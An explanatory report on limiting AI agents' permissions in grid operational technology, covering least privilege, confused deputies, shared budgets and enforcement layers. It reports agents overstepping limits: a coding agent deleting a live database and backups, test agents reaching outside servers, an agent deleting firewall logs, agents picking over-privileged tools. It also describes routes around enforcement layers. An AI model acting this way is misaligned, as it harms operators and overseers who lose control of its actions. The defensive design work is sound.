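# Limiting what AI agents may do in critical infrastructure, and deciding which of their outputs to trust

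## AI agents and the control of infrastructure

Power grids, water systems and factories depend on operational technology (OT): the computers, controllers, sensors and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Most OT follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In the past few years, researchers have started to build AI agents for it. An agent uses an AI model to choose steps and call tools towards a goal, with limited human direction. It might look up the load on a power line, simulate the network, and then recommend that an operator open a switch or, with the right tool, open the switch itself.

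Mistakes in operational technology (OT) have physical effects, which can spread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its 2023 guide to OT security. A power company loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its transmission network, a large generator goes offline, and the imbalance cascades into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment plants. The example doesn't involve AI, but a mistake by an agent that can send commands to a grid could spread through the same dependencies.

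### The control loop and the layers above it

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a pipe or the voltage on a wire, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value the process should hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The process responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

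A solar inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, contains a loop of this kind. The inverter measures its output, compares it with an export limit, and adjusts how much power it lets through. The limit is a ceiling rather than a target, but an operator can send it to the inverter like any other setpoint.

The setpoint of one control loop often comes from another loop above it, and NIST gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People cannot reliably keep up with the fast loops, which is one reason for automating them. People supervise from a higher level through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from scattered sites into one control room and sends commands back out. A SCADA server might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, show the readings on the operators' screens, and issue new setpoints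 when an operator or a program requests them. Some field devices also act without waiting for the control room. For example, a protective relay can be programmed to open a breaker when it detects a fault.

Engineers commonly describe this stack with the Purdue model, which sorts OT and business systems into levels 0 to 5. In guidance written with seven other agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, use the model to show where AI is already used or could be. The table lists their examples alongside the parts of a local grid with solar generation.

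| Level | What sits there | On a local grid with solar | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Voltage sensors, switches, the power electronics in an inverter | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The inverter's controller | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Local supervision, including SCADA and operator screens | The system that polls the inverters and sends export limits | Early warning of equipment faults |
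| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored operating data | Voltage history, network studies | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, power trading | Language models and agents for office workflows and data analysis |

In this scheme, predictive models work mostly at levels 0 to 3, while language models work in the business layers, potentially on data exported from the OT network. This placement keeps language models at some distance from equipment, but the separation depends on the connections between levels. Readings travel up the stack and setpoints travel down, so an agent on a business server can change what an inverter does if a path of commands leads there.

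Judging an agent's proposals depends heavily on two pieces of software that sit between the sensor readings and the commands. Operators never see the whole grid directly, because sensors are sparse, their readings are noisy, and some readings arrive late or not at all. The first piece of software therefore uses the available readings to calculate a state estimate, which is the inferred present condition of the grid. The second is a network twin, a computer model of the grid that engineers use to predict what a change would do. Its core is a power-flow solver, which takes the power entering and leaving at each bus (a connection point on the network) and finds the voltages and flows that satisfy the laws of physics. Each bus's power balance depends on the voltages of its neighbours, so extra solar power from one rooftop shifts the voltage along the whole street.

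A network twin that starts from a bad state estimate will produce a precise answer about a grid that does not exist.

Many hazardous plants, typically chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that trips equipment when a reading crosses a dangerous limit. NIST notes that designers often keep it independent of ordinary control so that a failure in the control system cannot disable it, although some modern versions exchange data with the control system. On a local grid, the nearest counterpart is the protective relay. It is much better to avoid sending a bad command than to rely on these devices, because they act only when conditions are close to dangerous and tripping can itself cause disruption. For example, a relay that disconnects a line to protect it may also cut off the customers on that line.

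### How an agent differs from other automation

Conventional automation applies fixed rules, such as closing a valve when the tank is full. An engineer can read these rules and work out what the system will do for any input.

A narrow learned controller replaces the written rule with a machine-learning model fitted to data. People can't read the model's reasoning as they can read a rule, but it always takes the same list of measurements and returns the same kind of output, such as a reactive-power setting for one inverter. A few lines of ordinary code can keep that output within a range.

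A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build some randomness into it, so the same question can get different answers. An LLM on its own has no contact with equipment. It becomes the core of an agent when the software around it lets it call tools and feeds the results back to it.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes an agent's work as a loop of thoughts, actions and observations. In its example, an agent checks whether a grid could survive the loss of a particular line. The agent retrieves the network's layout and present operating point, calls a power-flow solver with the line removed, inspects the resulting voltages and flows, and may then call an optimiser to look for a remedy. Each step depends on the previous result, and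 the number of steps is not known at the start.

The tutorial also separates read tools, which only retrieve or compute information, from write tools, which change something, for example by sending a control command, updating a schedule or submitting a market bid. Rojas and colleagues want write tools to sit behind safeguards such as simulation, rule checks or human approval.

A faulty learned controller produces bad values for the one setting it controls, whereas a faulty agent can choose the wrong tool, use the right tool on the wrong equipment, or issue a series of commands that each look reasonable but together cause harm. The damage an agent can do depends more on which tools it can use than on its underlying model.

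An agent was also slower in one of the tutorial's experiments, taking about 30 seconds to produce a schedule that the solver alone produced in under a second. A delay like that makes such agents too slow for the fastest control loops and limits them to the slower supervisory work of diagnosing problems, planning and choosing setpoints.

### What grid agents do so far

The systems in the tutorial are reasonably representative of that work, and Rojas and colleagues built three agents that show its range. In all three, the language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the outcome, while conventional solvers do the arithmetic.

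PFAgent answers questions about power flow, using only a simulated network. The researchers tested it on four standard networks of 14 to 118 buses, with 40 random variations of each. They also tested the underlying language models, all recent (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), without a solver. PFAgent reproduced the solver's voltages almost exactly, which the researchers call expected, since the solver had computed them. Without the solver, the models' average voltage error on the 57-bus network ranged from 0.087 to 0.100 per unit (a fraction of the nominal voltage). The range that the study treats as acceptable, 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, is only 0.10 wide.

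EVAgent schedules electric car charging. In a test on 20 days of recorded charging sessions from a site in California, with the site's total load capped at 50 kilowatts, it matched the optimiser's schedule every day. GPT-4o without the optimiser produced schedules whose peak load averaged 76.9 kilowatts, above the cap. The schedules were sent to a checking program, not to real chargers.

GridDebugAgent comes closest to controlling infrastructure. It receives a faulty power network, proposes a remedy such as lowering a generator's voltage setpoint or disconnecting some load, applies it to the simulated network, reruns the power flow and tries again if violations remain. It fully repaired 17 of 39 test scenarios and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. The repair rate fell with network size, from 61.5% on 14 buses to 23.1% on 57. A language model that could propose only one action,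 with no simulation feedback, repaired 3 of the 39. GridDebugAgent had both a solver and the chance to retry, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. GridDebugAgent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

The agent's retrying deserves more attention than its score. On the 57-bus network, it made an average of 42.5 tool calls per scenario. Trial and error is harmless in a simulation, but on a live grid each failed attempt could be a real switching operation that affects customers. An agent that works this way would have to experiment on a simulated copy of the network and send only its final choice of action to the real one.

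The tutorial reviews two other systems with the same status. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) present *GridMind*, which they describe as an early prototype. It answers an engineer's questions about generation costs and possible line failures by calling solvers, and they tested it on standard networks. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) go further towards action in *Grid-Agent*, which they describe as an exploration and not a production-ready product. Their agents plan switching, battery use and load reductions, then try the plan on a sandboxed copy of the network, where a validation step can reverse it.

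None of these five experiments put an agent in charge of a working grid. Utilities may be testing agents they have not written about, so the papers do not show how widely agents are used. Despite its name, *Grid-Mind* (2026) is about a different system, one for studying requests to connect new generators. It describes language-model agents for power system operations as being at "an early stage of development". Rojas and colleagues list real-time control among the tasks that remain open.

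### A request to release solar power

A feeder is the line that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Suppose the voltage on one feeder must not exceed 1.05 per unit, which is 5% above nominal. If the nominal voltage is 11 kilovolts, the limit is 11.55 kilovolts.

Rooftop solar pushes towards that ceiling. On a sunny midday with little demand nearby, the panels send power back towards the substation, and the local voltage rises. The tutorial includes an example in which a bus near many panels reaches 1.063. For a simple line, engineers approximate the change in voltage as

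ΔV ≈ (R × ΔP + X × ΔQ) / V

where R and X are the line's resistance and reactance (its opposition to alternating current), ΔP is the extra real power that the panels inject, and ΔQ is the extra reactive power, the part that oscillates between equipment and grid without doing useful work. More exported power raises the voltage. An inverter that absorbs reactive power makes ΔQ negative and pulls the voltage down again.

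The operator of the feeder has capped its solar units at 60% of their rated output. In the early afternoon a factory starts up and demand rises. The highest voltage on the feeder is now 1.042, according to the state estimate. An AI agent that monitors the feeder asks to raise the export limits to 80% and attaches a claim that the voltage will stay within its limit. Raising the limits would be useful because the panels could already produce the extra power, which the cap is wasting.

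For example, if the line resistance is 0.05 per unit and solar power increases by 0.12 per unit, with reactive power unchanged, the voltage rises by about 0.006, to 1.048. The request looks safe, with a margin of 0.002. But if a faulty sensor has lowered the estimate and the true starting voltage is 1.045, the same change raises the voltage to 1.051, which is over the limit. It also matters a good deal how the agent got its number, because the margin is smaller than the average error that all three language models made on the 30-bus and larger networks when they computed voltages without a solver.

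The operator must decide separately whether the agent may change the export limits and whether to rely on its claim that the change is safe. The first decision concerns permission, a rule stating which action an agent may take, on which equipment, within what limits and under what conditions. The operator can write this rule weeks in advance, and it could allow this agent to adjust these inverters up to 80% during daylight. The second decision concerns output trust, a receiving system's decision to rely on a particular output for a particular use. It has to be made at the time, because it depends on this afternoon's sensor readings, the age of the state estimate and whether the network twin has the factory's switch in the right position.

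Whether an agent is allowed to act and whether its output is correct are separate questions. An agent with valid permission may be wrong about the voltage, in which case its bad command goes through. An agent with no write tool may be right, and an engineer can then check its calculation and raise the limits by hand. The more worrying case is an agent that has no write tool and reports a wrong number. If it reports that the feeder has room for more solar, a scheduling program may read the report and raise the limits, pushing the voltage over 1.05 per unit even though the agent never sent a command to an inverter.

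## What a permission covers

An operator who lets an agent "adjust the solar inverters" still has to decide how far the agent may move a limit, how often it may do so, and what happens once another agent has used up the feeder's spare capacity.

Under NIST's definition of attribute-based access control (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), each decision depends on the attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. That covers most of what an office database needs. Physical equipment also responds to amounts, so a permission for infrastructure is better understood as eight conditions that a request must meet together: identity, action type, equipment, size of change, rate, time window, grid state and cumulative total.

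To write one for the solar case, suppose the feeder has ten large rooftop sites, each rated at 1 MW. Raising a site's export limit from 60% to 80% releases up to 200 kW. On a 10 MW base, the extra 0.12 per unit in the earlier calculation is 1.2 MW, or six sites' worth. That increase raised the voltage from 1.042 to 1.048, and the operator wants to keep the remaining 0.002 as a margin for error, so this afternoon's headroom is 1.2 MW.

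| Condition | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Identity | The feeder-monitoring agent, using its own credential |
| Action type | Raise an export limit, or return it to 60% |
| Equipment | The ten named solar sites on this feeder |
| Size of change | At most 200 kW per site, and never above 80% of its rating |
| Rate | At most one release every two minutes by this agent |
| Time window | 10:00 to 16:00, until the end of the month |
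| Grid state | A state estimate less than a minute old, and a predicted highest voltage of no more than 1.048 |
| Cumulative total | No more than the current headroom (1.2 MW this afternoon), counting every agent and every earlier release still in force |

Software can check the action, the site and the size of the change from the request alone. Checking the rate and the total requires a record of past actions, and checking the grid state requires fresh measurements. If any of this information is missing, the software should refuse the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle "fail-safe defaults", meaning that nobody has access unless a rule grants it.

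A permission is easy to confuse with identity, technical capability or autonomy. Identity establishes which agent is asking, not what it may do. Technical capability is what the agent's tools and network connections let it do, which is often more than it is permitted to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a credential that means only "may send mail", so a mail server that checks the credential correctly would still deliver any message to anyone. A SCADA server that checks only for "may write setpoints" would likewise fail to enforce the limits in the table above.

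An agent's permissions are separate from its autonomy, which is how much it does between human decisions. An agent could study a feeder all day without supervision and have no permission to change anything. One that needs a person to approve every step could still have permission to open any breaker on the network.

### From reading to changing the rules

The action types can be ranked roughly by how much power they give the agent. At the first level, the agent reads voltages and forecasts. At the second, it recommends an action to an operator, such as raising site 4 to 80%. At the third, it prepares the command, with the site and value filled in, for someone else to release. At the fourth, it executes the command itself. At the fifth, it changes the rules, for instance by editing the 80% ceiling.

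Preparing is a useful middle step because it gives the operator an alternative to refusing outright. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risk of agents' actions, would replace an action that exceeds the agent's authority with a weaker one. The software might do a dry run and record what would have changed, draft the action for a person to sign, or pause the agent and pass the request to an operator. On the feeder, a release beyond the headroom could become a draft that the operator can send if demand rises again.

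A prepared command may also no longer be permitted by the time it is sent. An agent might prepare a release at 13:00, with the factory running, and an operator might send it at 15:30, after the factory has shut down. The voltage condition no longer holds when the inverter receives the command. The system therefore has to check the whole permission again at the moment of execution.

### Least privilege

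Saltzer and Schroeder are also usually cited for the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access the job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks this down for agents into which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent passes, what data it gets back, and what it hands to a sub-agent. An agent that releases solar power does not need a breaker tool or access to customer bills, and a sub-agent that fetches the weather forecast for it does not need write access.

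Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

Trimming an agent's permissions to fit its plan doesn't help if the plan itself is too intrusive. Zhou and Zhang define G as the set of permissions an agent holds and A(π) as the set that plan π needs. They say the agent should look for a good enough plan with A(π) ⊆ G before anyone considers widening G. For example, the agent could find out whether the factory has started up by reading the load on the feeder or by logging in to the factory's own energy system. Even if the agent had only the permissions the second plan needs, it could still get into the factory's system.

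### Authority without permission

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read the file without the permission. His authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the access rules. Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different.

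For infrastructure, the definition of an agent's effective authority has to cover whatever the agent can bring about in practice, including through people or systems that act on its outputs. Three cases show how far that authority can exceed the agent's permissions.

**A read-only agent whose reports are always acted on.** If the scheduling program always acts on the monitoring agent's reports, the agent has effective authority over every export limit that the scheduler changes in response. Restricting the format of the report doesn't reduce this authority. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that takes only a yes or no from a source on whether a draft is approved for release, and that answer decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation. In the same way, a report that contains only "headroom: yes" could release 1.2 MW. The operator should write a permission for the link between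 report and scheduler, with the same limits on sites, size and total as for a command.

If a person stands between the agent and the equipment, the agent's authority depends on what that person does with a wrong report. An engineer who recalculates the voltage reduces that authority considerably, but one who forwards every recommendation does little except add a delay.

An agent that isn't permitted to operate a switch can still cause it to operate if it can edit the settings that control it. Suppose an automatic scheme opens a switch when the feeder voltage exceeds 1.06 per unit, and the voltage is now 1.042. If the agent lowers the threshold to 1.04, the scheme will open the switch at the next reading, although someone reviewing the agent's permissions would find no mention of the switch.

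Saltzer and Schroeder described the general form of this problem fifty years ago. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a file, one must check the file's access list, then whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For the feeder, this means treating a setting as part of the equipment it controls, and following the chain of permissions up to a rule that only named people can edit.

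A low-privilege agent can get a more privileged one to act for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

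Language-model agents are particularly exposed to this because they take requests in ordinary language. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six government agencies (CISA, 2026), describes a scenario in which an agent installs software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions cover the deletion. On the feeder, a forecasting agent with no write access might similarly message the voltage agent that the sky is clearing and all ten sites should be released.

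It is better to give each agent explicit permission to *request* certain actions, and to check that permission along with the deputy's own. If the deputy instead refused everything that the requester may not do directly, the forecasting agent could never ask for anything useful.

Delegation, where one agent deliberately passes part of its authority to another, needs similar care. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every step in the chain to be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several forms of delegation, from an unconditional right to act on someone's behalf to delegation with conditions, a maximum chain length or several approvers. Unconditional delegation should not be allowed on a feeder. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey issue credentials that each agent can narrow but not widen before passing them on,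 so a voltage agent with authority over ten sites could give a helper authority over two of them, but not over an eleventh site.

Withdrawing a permission is harder than granting one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them, and argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents mid-task. Even an interruption doesn't undo physical effects. If the operator withdraws the permission after an inverter has accepted the 80% limit, the limit stays at 80% until a new command returns it to 60%.

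*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to search for such paths before deployment. The method draws a graph of the agents, with an arrow from one to another if the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages, provided the potential influence is above a threshold the organisation sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach. The method overcounts on purpose, since a path between two agents doesn't mean that one can command the other. It also covers only agents, so an operator would have to add the scheduling program and the control-room staff to the graph.

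### Safe one at a time, unsafe together

Agents can also break a limit together when each one stays within its own permission. Suppose ten agents each manage one solar site, and each asks to release 200 kW, which is within its limit. The voltage formula predicts that a single release will raise the voltage from 1.042 to about 1.043. If all ten agents send their requests within the same minute, every check uses the same state estimate and passes. Together the agents release 2 MW when there is only 1.2 MW of headroom, and the voltage rises to about 1.052, above the limit of 1.05.

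Spacing the requests out may not help. If thin cloud is holding the panels' output just below 60%, raising the limits has no immediate effect. One agent could then release all ten sites over twenty minutes while the voltage stayed at 1.042, and the whole 2 MW would arrive when the cloud cleared.

Dividing the headroom equally would be safe but wasteful. Each agent would get 120 kW, no site could release its full 200 kW, and the share of an idle agent would go unused. It is better to keep one budget for the whole feeder and let a release go ahead only if

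power already released + power reserved for pending commands + new release ≤ headroom

The first six releases use up the 1.2 MW. A seventh would make 1.4 MW, so the system refuses it.

Zhou and Zhang stress that checking the remaining budget and reserving part of it must be one indivisible step, because otherwise two agents can both see the last 200 kW and both take it. If a command times out, the reservation has to stay until a reading shows whether the inverter received the command. Ordinary software handles a timeout by repeating the same request under the same identifier, so that the receiver can recognise the duplicate, but an agent may make a new plan instead. Setting site 4 to 80% twice does no harm, but an agent that gives up on site 4 and releases site 5 instead could end up releasing both.

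The budget also has to count earlier releases that are still in effect. If it reset every hour, the agents could release 1.2 MW at 11:00 and another 0.8 MW at 12:00, with the first six sites still at 80%. Capacity should return to the budget only when a limit goes back down. If the factory shuts down, the headroom shrinks, perhaps to nothing, so some of the existing releases have to be reversed. Budgets for irreversible harm work differently. In the one that *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes for military agents, each action adds a score between 0 and 1 to a running total, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the total reaches its limit.

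*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tests a shared budget in a simulation of purchasing agents. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated a total exposure of $250,000. A price alert made all of them more likely to buy at once. With only individual limits, every purchase passed its check, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget kept the exposure within the tolerance in every run. With a circuit breaker, which stopped the fleet once losses reached the tolerance, the fleet ended at 2.2 times the tolerance if the breaker's information was 50 time steps old.

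The simulation didn't include language models or power lines, and the factor of 48 mostly reflects a fixed tolerance and a growing fleet. The underlying arithmetic still applies to a feeder. The result also depends on charging each action correctly. When the simulated charges were half what they should have been, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Kilowatts are a poor basis for the charge because 200 kW at the far end of a line, where the resistance back to the substation might be twice as high, raises the voltage about twice as much. A careful operator would charge each release for its effect on voltage, which needs a physical check as well as a ledger.

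### The May 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is written for IT environments and refers readers to separate guidance from December 2025 on governing AI in OT. But its intended readers include infrastructure operators, and much of its advice on permissions applies to them.

The agencies say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also want permissions limited to exact resources, operations and timeframes, and a central service that checks every request as it arrives. If software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. On a feeder, an old decision can be dangerous even without an attacker, because the factory may have shut down since.

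To identify agents, the agencies recommend giving each one its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a register of authorised agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key not on the register. If ten agents shared one key, the operator could not tell which had exceeded its rate limit. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and high-impact actions should require a credential issued just before they are taken. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it does not undo commands the thief has already sent.

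The guidance also bars agents from changing their own privileges, and calls for delegated permissions to expire and for the chain of grants to be recorded. It suggests separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. Operators should deploy agents gradually, giving them more access and autonomy as evaluation supports it, and less after failures. An operator might start the solar agent on reports, move it to prepared commands, then allow it to release a single site. The agencies give no threshold for moving from one stage to the next.

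They support all this with hypothetical scenarios, not measurements, so it is best read as the judgement of security specialists. The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is hard to apply to the solar case, because an operator can reverse a release quickly, but a bad one affects every customer on the feeder. On a cautious reading, the agent could recommend and prepare releases but not execute them.

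### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions block some useful work. By the voltage formula, eight releases would bring the example feeder to just under 1.05, but the budget allows only six. The margin therefore blocks up to 400 kW that would have been safe if the sensors were right. Even this margin is smaller than the sensor error in the earlier example.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation shows a similar trade-off. The shared budget let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the burst that followed, and later purchases had to wait until the budget was renewed. Doubling the budget let more through, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Letting a human authority approve a limited number of extra purchases worked better. It restored 93% of the activity after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which someone had knowingly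 accepted.

Upkeep is a less visible burden. Sites join the feeder, ratings change, and a software update can alter what a tool does without changing its name. Zhou and Zhang note that checks block legitimate work if a tool's description lists too many effects, and miss violations if it lists too few. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that organisations gave people broad permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a narrow permission from it automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of a lasting identity. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a task description can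 be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may lead to too broad a permission. Because a feeder has only a handful of routine tasks, engineers can probably avoid this problem by writing those permissions by hand.

Every refusal or request for approval also creates pressure to widen the permission. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that people who must constantly authorise actions they did not initiate will tire and start approving automatically. In another scenario from the May 2026 guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool later inherits that access and can change contracts and approve payments.

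Some of the friction is avoidable. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations, so the operator could approve one plan for six sites instead of six separate releases. The operator can also record each refused release and the voltage that followed. If the formula keeps predicting 1.048 after six releases and independent meters keep showing 1.046, there is a reasonable case for allowing a seventh.

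## Enforcing limits outside the model

The simplest way to apply the solar agent's permission is to write it into the prompt, the text instructions given to the model. The prompt might limit releases to 200 kW per site, prohibit going above 80%, and require the agent to stop at 16:00, but nothing stops the model from breaking these rules. With an enforced limit, separate software checks each request against the permission and refuses any that violate it. This works the same way whether the agent misread the rule, lost track of it, or obeyed a malicious message to ignore it.

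Instructions help considerably. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 broke the test policies in 98.5% of cases without seeing them and in 14.8% with them in its prompt. The first figure suggests that the test cases made violations likely, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Still, a failure rate of about one in seven is far too high for a rule that protects a feeder.

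The effect of an instruction also varies between models. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes 800 runs in which language models planned responses to security incidents. The same policy text slightly reduced GPT-5.2's violations and greatly increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's. All the violations concerned rules that required approval. An operator who tests a prompt on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

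Using a second language model to check the first doesn't solve the problem. In the *AgentPolicyForge* tests, general-purpose models serving as separate guards let through 10% to 17% of violations. A guard trained for the job let through about 8% on the kinds of cases it had trained on. A language model may be the only practical guard for a vague rule such as "don't alarm customers", but ordinary code can compare 85 with 80 correctly every time.

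### One request through the layer

An enforcement layer is software that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces limits. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built one for an agent that works with a network twin of the Greek transmission grid. The steps below mostly follow their design, applied to the solar feeder.

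Suppose that at 13:05 the monitoring agent wants to raise site 4 from 60% to 80%.

The agent writes its request in a fixed format, such as `tool: set_export_limit, site: 4, limit: 80`. The layer treats this text as data and never runs it as code. In the Greek system, the model can produce only a tool request or a final answer, and the layer rejects anything else. A sentence like "please open up all the solar sites" has no effect on the equipment.

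**Tool whitelist.** The layer checks that the tool is on a list of those the agent may use. If the agent had asked for `open_breaker`, the layer would have rejected the request at this step. A whitelist is safer than a list of forbidden tools because nobody has to think of every dangerous tool in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends listing approved versions as well as names, which helps when an update changes what a tool does.

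The layer then checks the argument values. Site 4 is one of the ten named sites, and the limit of 80 is within the permitted range. The layer would refuse site 11, a limit of 800, or a date that doesn't exist. A layer for a real feeder would also check the permission's other conditions here, including the age of the state estimate and how much of the shared budget is left.

A **step budget** limits each request to a fixed number of tool calls, five by default in the Greek system, so that an agent can't keep trying variations until one gets through. The right number depends on the task. Mylonas and colleagues found that the agent completed 87.5% of multi-step tasks with a budget of either five or eight calls, but 79.2% with three. GridDebugAgent would need a much bigger budget because it works by trial and error.

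If the tool has side effects, the layer pauses and creates an approval token, a code that permits one particular action once. The Greek system ties each token to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so an approval for site 4 at 80% can't be used for site 5. The operator confirms with a control on the screen, not by typing into the conversation, so a message claiming that a supervisor has already agreed doesn't count.

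Tokens in the Greek system expire after five minutes by default, so if an operator approved a command at 13:05 and forgot to send it until 15:30, the token would no longer be valid. But a factory could shut down at 13:07, while the token was still valid, so the layer has to check grid conditions again just before execution.

The layer should also mark the approval as used before it runs the tool, as in the design *Agenra* (2026) proposes for authorising agents' actions. If the connection fails halfway, the operator may have to approve the release again, but one approval can't produce two releases.

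**Execution.** The layer sends the command to the SCADA server, and the agent never contacts the server itself. If the layer refuses a request, it has to tell the agent. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a host-level monitor for agents, points out that an agent may otherwise continue as if the action had happened. A solar agent that wrongly treats site 4 as being at 80% will misread the next voltage measurement.

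**Audit record.** Finally, the layer stores the proposal, its arguments, the result of each check, the approval and the outcome. The Greek system records token use and action completion separately, so an engineer can find a release that an operator approved but that never finished.

The agent must not be able to edit its audit record. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. *Delegation Without Trust* adds the chain of delegation to a tamper-evident log, in which later changes leave a trace. An audit record lets engineers work out what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account, though it can't undo a bad release.

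### Every route to the equipment

All of these checks fail if the agent can bypass them. If the agent can also run code on a computer that can connect to the SCADA server, a short script could set site 4 to 100%, and the enforcement layer would have no record of it. *Kairos* notes that a monitor placed at the tool calls records only the actions an agent declares. Its design isolates the agent so that no unmonitored channel exists, then checks everything that goes in or out.

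Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a check that covers every access, resists tampering and is simple enough to verify. Covering every access is usually the hard part, because organisations add new access routes over the years without recognising them as such. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an April 2026 case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, a coding agent on a routine task in a test environment ran into a credential problem, then used an access token to delete the company's live database and its backups with one command. The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given".

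The hosting company, Railway, already gave anyone who deleted a database through its web dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and gave both routes the same delay. On the feeder, the equivalent mistake would be to require approval for export limits set on the operator's screen but not for those that arrive through a data-exchange interface.

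The other half of the solution is to keep the equipment's credentials away from the agent. The agent needs a key to identify itself to the enforcement layer, but the SCADA server should reject that key. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for cloud infrastructure in which every route that can make changes accepts only the broker's credentials. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a simulated grid, where the agent has no credentials for any actuator. An engineer can test the arrangement by logging in to the agent's computer and trying to change an inverter's settings with the agent's key, which should fail.

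*Delegation Without Trust* describes a broker that guards against token theft by issuing short-lived tokens that work only for the agent they name. A thief who copies a token to another machine can't use it, but someone who takes over the agent itself can still use whatever permissions that agent has.

This design relies heavily on the layer, which now holds the credentials for all ten solar sites and is therefore a more attractive target than the agent. The layer also depends on other components. *TwinGridShield* lists the monitor, the state estimate, the network model, the configured limits and the access policy for the actuators as assumptions behind its guarantee. Even *Agenra*, whose central checks run in code with mathematically proved properties, relies on ordinary software to carry requests to that code.

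In 2026, agents being tested by AI developers reached systems outside the tests when the test boundaries were misconfigured or had exploitable flaws. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Has an agent caused an outage?

A limited search of news reports found no power, water or transport outage traced to an AI agent's excessive permissions. This is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred, because companies often publish little about what went wrong.

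In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States disrupted flights, banking and email within days. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that officials and companies mostly blamed misconfigurations, faulty updates and technical errors, and played down the idea that AI agents were responsible. Several of the experts it quotes wanted a fuller investigation. In a preliminary analysis, the Federal Aviation Administration blamed the flight disruption on a technician's installation and configuration of a router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

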